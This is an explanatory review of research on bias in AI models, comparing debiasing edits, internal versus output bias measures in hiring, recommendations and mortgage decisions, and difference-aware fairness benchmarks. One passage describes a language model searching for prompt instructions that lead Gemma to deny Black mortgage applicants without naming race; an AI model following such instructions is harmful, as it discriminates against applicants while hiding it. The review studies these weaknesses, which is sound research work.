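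The table shows results for Janus-Pro-7B. Text distance measures how much descriptions of different groups, such as male and female CEOs, differ in meaning. Generation parity is 1 when the groups are equally common in generated images and 0 when only one appears. Description skew is the average size of the skew in the concepts the model assigns to CMSC images. The last column shows results for ordinary counterfactual fine-tuning, with every attribute balanced in the training data.

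| | Before | OmniDebias, weight edit | OmniDebias, fine-tuned | Counterfactual fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text distance, gender (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Text distance, race | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Text distance, age | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Generation parity, gender (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Generation parity, race | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
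| Generation parity, age | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Description skew, gender (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Description skew, race | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Description skew, age | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Perplexity of text (lower is better) | 7.74 | 8.91 | 7.87 | 6.99 |

On this model, OmniDebias was the only method in the comparison that improved all nine fairness scores, but the improvements varied greatly in size. For two genders, a parity of 0.25 corresponds to a split of 87.5% to 12.5%, and 0.37 to about 81% to 19%, so the generated images were still heavily skewed. Naming the group in each prompt, which Lin and colleagues used as a reference for good performance, reached a parity of 0.46.

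The changes in text are much smaller. The average distance for gender fell only from 0.16 to 0.15, and adding "Please be fair in gender, race and age" to the prompt brought it to 0.14. The edit made a more noticeable difference in one example, where the original model wrote that many female CEOs are mothers who balance work and home, and the edited model left this out.

In image descriptions, counterfactual fine-tuning did far better on gender and race, but on age it did worse than no treatment. It had an advantage because it trained on labels giving the correct concept for each image, which OmniDebias did not use. An employer that has such labels and cares mainly about gender might reasonably prefer it.

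The researchers tested the methods on socioeconomic status, an attribute none of them had trained on. The distance between texts about wealthy and poor people fell from 0.35 to 0.32 with the weight edit and to 0.28 with fine-tuning. The fairness prompt, which didn't mention wealth, lowered it to 0.31, so only the fine-tuning result gives much support to the idea of a bias shared across attributes.

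The weight edit also improved every fairness score on BAGEL, though some only slightly. For example, the age skew in descriptions fell from 0.47 to 0.45.

Debiasing made Janus's text harder for another model, GPT-2, to predict. Perplexity, which measures this difficulty, rose by 15% after the weight edit but by less than 2% after fine-tuning. The other quality checks measured how well images matched their prompts and how good they looked. None tested whether Janus still answered factual questions correctly.

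### Stereotype or knowledge?

This omission matters because OmniDebias assumes that a shift that varies with context is a stereotype, when some of these shifts reflect factual knowledge. Changing a patient from a man to a woman should greatly raise the probability of breast cancer but hardly affect the probability of a broken arm. In pictures, male and female ballet dancers often wear different costumes, while male and female judges wear the same robes. The procedure's second step protects what the model knows about ballet or cancer in general, but not facts that depend on both the context and the person's gender.

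The 30° figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Representations are not perfectly linear, so even a harmless change, such as giving a person brown eyes instead of blue, might produce different shifts for CEOs and nurses. If those shifts also differed by 30°, the angle would be weak evidence of stereotyping.

Lin and colleagues' better evidence is that stereotypically male and female occupations tend to deviate in opposite directions. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so some must be positive and others negative, but they don't have to divide along stereotypical lines. At least part of the variation therefore probably reflects stereotypes.

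The assumption can fail in the other direction too. If a model represents women as less competent than men in every occupation, that bias is part of the average shift, and OmniDebias is designed to preserve it. A hiring model that scored every woman five points lower could keep doing so after the edit. Subtracting the average gender direction might correct that penalty but leave a penalty that applied only to female engineers. An auditor would need to check the overall gap, the gap within each occupation, and questions whose correct answers depend on gender.

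## Does a less biased representation produce less biased behaviour?

Most attempts to edit representations assume that weakening a model's internal representation of a protected attribute will make its output depend less on that attribute. LEACE guarantees equal average scores across groups only when a linear classifier makes the decision. In a full language model, an edit that removes only some of the difference between groups can even make the output less equal.

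For example, suppose a model scores résumés by subtracting one internal number from another, and both numbers are 3 higher when the résumé has a man's name. The differences cancel, so otherwise identical résumés from Daniel and Laura get the same score. If an edit equalises the first number but not the second, the distance between their representations falls from 4.2 to 3, but Daniel now scores 3 points lower than Laura.

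### Word vectors and the systems built on them

Researchers debiased word embeddings for years before anyone tested the assumption systematically. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared bias inside embeddings with bias in the systems that used them. For the first they used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which gives each word $w$ the score

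$$s(w,A,B)=\text{average similarity of } w \text{ to words in } A-\text{average similarity of } w \text{ to words in } B$$

If $A$ contains words about careers and $B$ words about family, the test compares the total score of male words with that of female words.

The researchers made embeddings more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They then trained systems for coreference resolution and hate speech detection on these embeddings, and measured how much more often each system made mistakes about one group than another. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, no relationship between bias in the embeddings and bias in the systems held in every setting. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation for coreference with word2vec embeddings, but there was none with fastText embeddings. In Spanish hate speech detection,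 there was no positive correlation overall for either women or migrants.

Some of this mismatch came from measuring different things. A later reanalysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), took the words for the embedding test from the application's own test data. It then found a moderate to high correlation for coreference, but still little or none for hate speech. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in the coreference system's F1 score, a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes an experiment in which a strong correlation vanished when the researchers measured internal bias on a different dataset.

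In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) report much stronger correlations in four language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the sentence contained "he" instead of "she". They did this once from the model's raw next-word probabilities and once with a multiple-choice prompt. The two sets of gaps correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. But next-word probabilities are outputs, so this is not evidence about hidden states. The size of the bias can also change despite a high correlation. In Llama 3 70B, the average gap was 22 percentage points from the raw probabilities and 10 with the prompt.

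Two outputs of the same model can also be almost unrelated. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) asked eight recent models to guess people's social status from Chilean surnames and, separately, to score matched applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet it scored applicants with the two kinds of surname almost equally. Across the eight models, the correlation between status associations and gaps in applicant scores was 0.20, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Nearly all the score gaps were also close to zero, which left little variation for the associations to predict.

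### One sentence in a request for films

The most direct recent test uses recommendations. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called FairGap from the histories of people who rated books, films and games. Each prompt lists what a user liked and asks for ten more titles in order. The prompts come in pairs that differ in one detail about the user, such as "The user is a woman" and "The user is a man". Other pairs change the user's race or age. They tested six open models with up to 34 billion parameters.

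To compare two lists, they used rank-biased overlap, which gives the top of the list more weight. If $A_d$ is the share of the first $d$ titles that the lists have in common, the output shift is

$$d_{\text{out}}=1-(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{10}p^{\,d-1}A_d,\qquad p=0.9$$

As printed, this formula gives 0.349 for two identical lists, because the weights add up to only 0.651. The paper reports averages as low as 0.074, so the researchers presumably divided the sum by 0.651. Identical lists then score 0 and lists with nothing in common score 1. Replacing the tenth title gives a shift of 0.006, swapping the first two titles gives 0.15, and replacing the first title gives 0.36.

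The internal shift compares the activations $h$ at the last token of the two prompts:

$$d_{\text{in}}=\sum_{\ell}w_\ell\left(1-\cos\big(h^{(a)}_\ell,h^{(b)}_\ell\big)\right)$$

Here $\ell$ runs over four depths: a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model, and the end. The weights $w_\ell$ add up to 1 and are larger at depths where a linear probe can identify the attribute more easily.

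Changing one sentence often changed the list a lot, with average output shifts mostly between 0.4 and 0.98. But larger changes in activations did not reliably accompany larger changes in users' lists. The rank correlation between the two shifts, averaged over the six models, ranged from 0.04 to 0.22 depending on the domain and attribute. Across individual conditions, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.38.

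These correlations depend on which tokens the activations come from, so "internal bias" is not a single quantity. For Llama 8B and gender, the correlation was 0.06 at the last token, 0.18 when averaging activations over the whole prompt, and −0.24 when averaging them over the words that state the gender.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues also emphasise users whose lists stay stable while their activations move, a change that an audit of outputs would miss. When they split each measure at its median, 23.4% of users in one condition fell into this group. If the two measures were unrelated, we would expect 25%, so the figure adds little to the weak correlation. It also doesn't show that the hidden change harms those users.

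### Smaller internal differences, larger output differences

A correlation across users doesn't show how editing the model would affect its behaviour, so Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues tested an edit. They took the difference between the model's average activations for men and for women, and zeroed the component of the activations along that direction. They did this at the five layers where the groups differed most, and only while the model processed the prompt, not while it generated the list.

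| Model and domain | Internal shift before | Internal shift after | Output shift before | Output shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, books | 0.00324 | 0.00194 | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, films | 0.00683 | 0.00092 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3 32B, films | 0.00108 | 0.00014 | 0.359 | 0.764 |

For Qwen3 32B, the internal shift fell 7.8-fold by the researchers' calculation, while the output shift more than doubled. The internal shift fell and the output shift rose in all three tests, each with at least 6,000 users. This is good evidence that a lower internal shift does not guarantee more similar recommendations. The internal reduction is less impressive than it looks, because the edit removes the component that separates the groups. It was also uneven. The paper describes 3- to 8-fold reductions, but its figures for books give a 1.7-fold reduction.

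Three of the six rows in the paper's summary of the interventions are estimates. They cover race in films and in books with Mistral 7B, and age with a Gemma model. The researchers assumed that steering would reduce the internal shift 7.8-fold, as it did for Qwen3 32B, and that the output shift would rise towards its maximum. The appendix that the table cites for the method describes only the three measured tests, not how the researchers estimated the higher output shifts. These estimates are based on the paper's hypothesis, so they cannot count as evidence for it.

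The same table includes a recommendation to rewrite the prompt as a safer way to reduce output shift. According to a note, the estimated rows assume a 5% reduction. The rows marked as measurements show the same reduction (0.400 to 0.380, 0.381 to 0.362 and 0.359 to 0.341). Three experiments are unlikely to all give scores that match a 5% reduction to three decimal places. The appendix on prompts reports tests only for Llama 8B, which isn't in the table. The benefit of better prompts therefore seems to be assumed in every row.

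### How much would a harmless edit change?

The output shift in the measured rows can't be negative, so anything that makes the model's lists less stable raises it, whether or not gender is involved. Repeating the same prompt would not reveal this instability, because the models always chose the most probable next token and should produce nearly the same list every time. A better baseline would be the output shift from a rewording that keeps the meaning, such as replacing "The user is a woman" with "This user is a woman".

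*Compared to What?* (2026) shows why such a baseline matters. The study changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and, separately, made edits that preserved the meaning. The model's answer changed about equally often, in 14.9% of cases after the gender edits and 14.1% after the others. Without the second figure, a reader might have attributed all the changes in the first to gender.

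FairGap offers weak evidence of the same sensitivity. Across four descriptions of the age contrast, Llama 8B's output shift ranged from 0.47 for "a 25-year-old" versus "a 55-year-old" to 0.64 for people in their 30s versus their 60s. The ages changed along with the wording, so this range doesn't isolate the effect of wording, but it is wider than the increase for Qwen2.5 7B on films after steering.

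The edit may have made the models more sensitive to gender or just less stable. If Qwen3 32B had become less stable, its output shift would have risen for any small change to the prompt. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing the effect of a harmless wording change before and after steering. Removing a random direction at the same five layers could serve as a second control. The steering results include neither control, and they don't show whether the recommendations still suited the users' tastes.

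### Equal decisions with race still inside

A model's outputs can also be nearly equal across groups while its activations differ. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the Black applicants and 27.27% of the White ones, and only 22 pairs received different decisions. Yet the difference between the groups' average activations grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then nearly disappeared in the final layer.

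The researchers then steered the model by adding 40 times this difference to its activations at layers 18 to 24. For 32 White applicants whom the model had approved, this turned nearly all the approvals into denials. The same kind of edit rarely turned a denial into an approval. In Qwen2.5 14B, approvals of Black applicants were the easiest to reverse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the edit did not reliably reverse decisions.

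These edits are far larger than the differences that names cause in ordinary use. The original difference was about 1% of the size of an activation, so multiplying it by 40 changes the activation by roughly 40%. As a control, the researchers used differences between two sets of names from the same race, which had much less effect. But those vectors were also much shorter, so the same multiplier produced a smaller edit. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would have better tested whether race in particular caused the reversals.

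In a more realistic test that changed only the prompt, another language model ran four searches for instructions that would make Gemma deny Black applicants without mentioning race. The most effective instructions were to favour applicants whose "overall presentation", including name and region, suggested social credibility. Given these instructions and new applications, Gemma approved 37.6% of White applicants and 10.0% of Black ones. The least successful search produced a gap of only 1.8 percentage points. A lender that finds equal approval rates with the original prompt therefore cannot assume they will stay equal if someone rewrites the instructions.

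### When a model stops treating "black" as a race

In the studies so far, a model's internal representation of race or gender is at best harmless, but Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that a model sometimes needs to represent race to avoid a stereotype. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and safe.

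The experiments used two kinds of prompts. An explicit prompt asks how far the model agrees that "black" is related to "revolver", for example. An implicit prompt gives the model "black", "white", "revolver" and "wallet" and asks it to pair them up. Other prompts replace the objects with words for guilt and innocence or with pleasant and unpleasant words. The ideal rate of agreement is 0% for explicit prompts. For implicit prompts it is 50%, which is what random pairing would give.

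| Negative associations with "black" | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.13% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much stronger. The aligned model's implicit bias rate was only 38.5% when the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white". When the prompts stated that "black" and "white" were colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation. This suggests that the aligned model was already treating the two words as colours.

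To test this, the researchers took the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They did this with the smaller Llama 3 8B. If $\Delta P$ is the average change in the probability of an answer, their race-blind score is

$$r=\Delta P_{\text{colour}}-\Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

A positive score means that the inserted activation makes the model more likely to answer "colour". The aligned model scored 0.188 with the ordinary implicit prompts, 0.189 when the prompts specified colours, and −0.345 when they used names. The base model scored −0.022 with the ordinary prompts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model has learned to avoid racial stereotypes, but does so only when it represents the subject as race.

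Their remedy is to strengthen the representation of race. In one version, they recorded the activations for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them into the implicit prompts. This lowered the 8B model's bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

In the other version, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 431 ambiguous questions about "black" and "white", with answers that treated the words as races. Bias fell to 42.4%, slightly below the ideal of 50%. Fine-tuning only layers 1 to 20 worked equally well, and also reduced the rate of explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5% and biased answers on the BBQ questions about stereotypes from 46.5% to 26.4%. The model then failed to give a clear answer 3.7% of the time, up from 0.7% before fine-tuning, compared with 16.8% when the researchers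 fine-tuned all the layers.

The substitution is better evidence than the fine-tuning that recognising race matters, because it changes little else. The fine-tuning examples also taught the model to talk about discrimination, which could have reduced bias by itself. Neither experiment directly identified the safety mechanism that recognising race is supposed to trigger.

The implicit test may also not measure racial bias. Many revolvers are black, so a model could pair the colour with the object without associating Black people with weapons. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if a reader could reasonably see it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That standard is sensible for text that people will read, but the results with names give no reason to think that the aligned model would treat a Black job applicant worse.

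### Questions that require group differences

A model may also need a protected attribute to answer correctly. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, criticise the common view that any difference in treatment is bias. A model that ignored group differences could score perfectly on 32 of the 37 language-model fairness benchmarks they reviewed.

United States law provides several counterexamples. The military draft applies only to men. A synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates. A shop that bans headwear may have to allow a hijab but not a baseball cap. In medicine, a 30-year-old woman with sudden lower abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test, while a man with the same symptom does not. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which medical models that ignored race were worse at correcting racial disparities. Their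 benchmark contains legal questions but no medical ones.

It consists of eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Let $A$ be the number of correct answers in the first half, and $F$ the number of times the model wrongly singles out a group in the second half. The two scores are

$$\text{difference awareness}=\frac{A}{1000},\qquad \text{contextual awareness}=\frac{A}{A+F}$$

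A model with 600 correct answers and 200 false distinctions would score 0.60 and 0.75. A model that always treated groups the same would have a difference awareness of 0, even if it did well on ordinary fairness tests.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on these benchmarks. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. When the researchers added instructions to avoid bias, difference awareness fell in nearly every test. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither gender was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences also led them to make more false distinctions.

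These experiments changed prompts, not activations, so they do not establish that erasing gender would have the same effect. It seems likely, though, because a model without information about a patient's gender has no basis for recommending or ruling out a pregnancy test. Karvonen and Marks say they want to neutralise the influence of race and gender on decisions without removing the model's information about either. But they did not test the model on questions whose answers depend on a person's race or gender. A company could limit the risk by applying the edit only to tasks where the attribute should not matter, such as résumé screening.

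### Why the hiring edits might have worked

Karvonen and Marks's edit nearly closed the gaps in interview rates, while the edit in FairGap made recommendations less alike. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Hiring | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Yes or no, sometimes after short reasoning | Ten titles in order |
| Measure | Difference between groups' interview rates | Average distance between paired lists |
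| Layers edited | All | Five |
| Tokens edited | Prompt and answer | Prompt only |
| Edit | Move to the midpoint | Set to zero |
| Models | Mistral and Gemma | Qwen |

The following explanation is a hypothesis, because no experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

If a model strongly favours "yes" in a yes-or-no decision, a slight change in its activations leaves the answer the same. A list of ten titles is more likely to change, because any of the titles can change and each new one influences those after it. If an edit had a 3% chance of changing each title independently, it would change at least one in 26% of lists.

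The two studies' measures could widen this difference. Opposite changes cancel out in the gap between interview rates, as in the earlier example of engineers and nurses, but they add up in FairGap's average distance. An edit that made decisions partly random could therefore look successful in one study and harmful in the other.

Editing only five layers may also leave gender information in the others, and later layers could use or rebuild it. In the invented example at the start, equalising one number but not the other created a new gap. Nguyen and Tan edited a single layer, and their edit failed when the prompt's format changed, even though the model only had to accept or reject an applicant. So a simple output is probably not enough by itself to make an edit work reliably.

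Zeroing may also disturb a model more than moving activations to the midpoint does, as it did with Gemma-3. But zeroing worked on two of the other models that Karvonen and Marks tried, and nobody has compared the two edits on the Qwen models in FairGap.

One could separate these explanations by running both tasks on Qwen3 32B with each kind of edit, at five layers and at all layers. Each of the eight combinations would need the harmless wording change and the random direction as controls. If zeroing is the cause, moving activations to the midpoint should keep the film lists stable even when the edit covers only five layers. If the length of the output matters most, the lists should become less alike with either edit, while the hiring decisions stay nearly equal.
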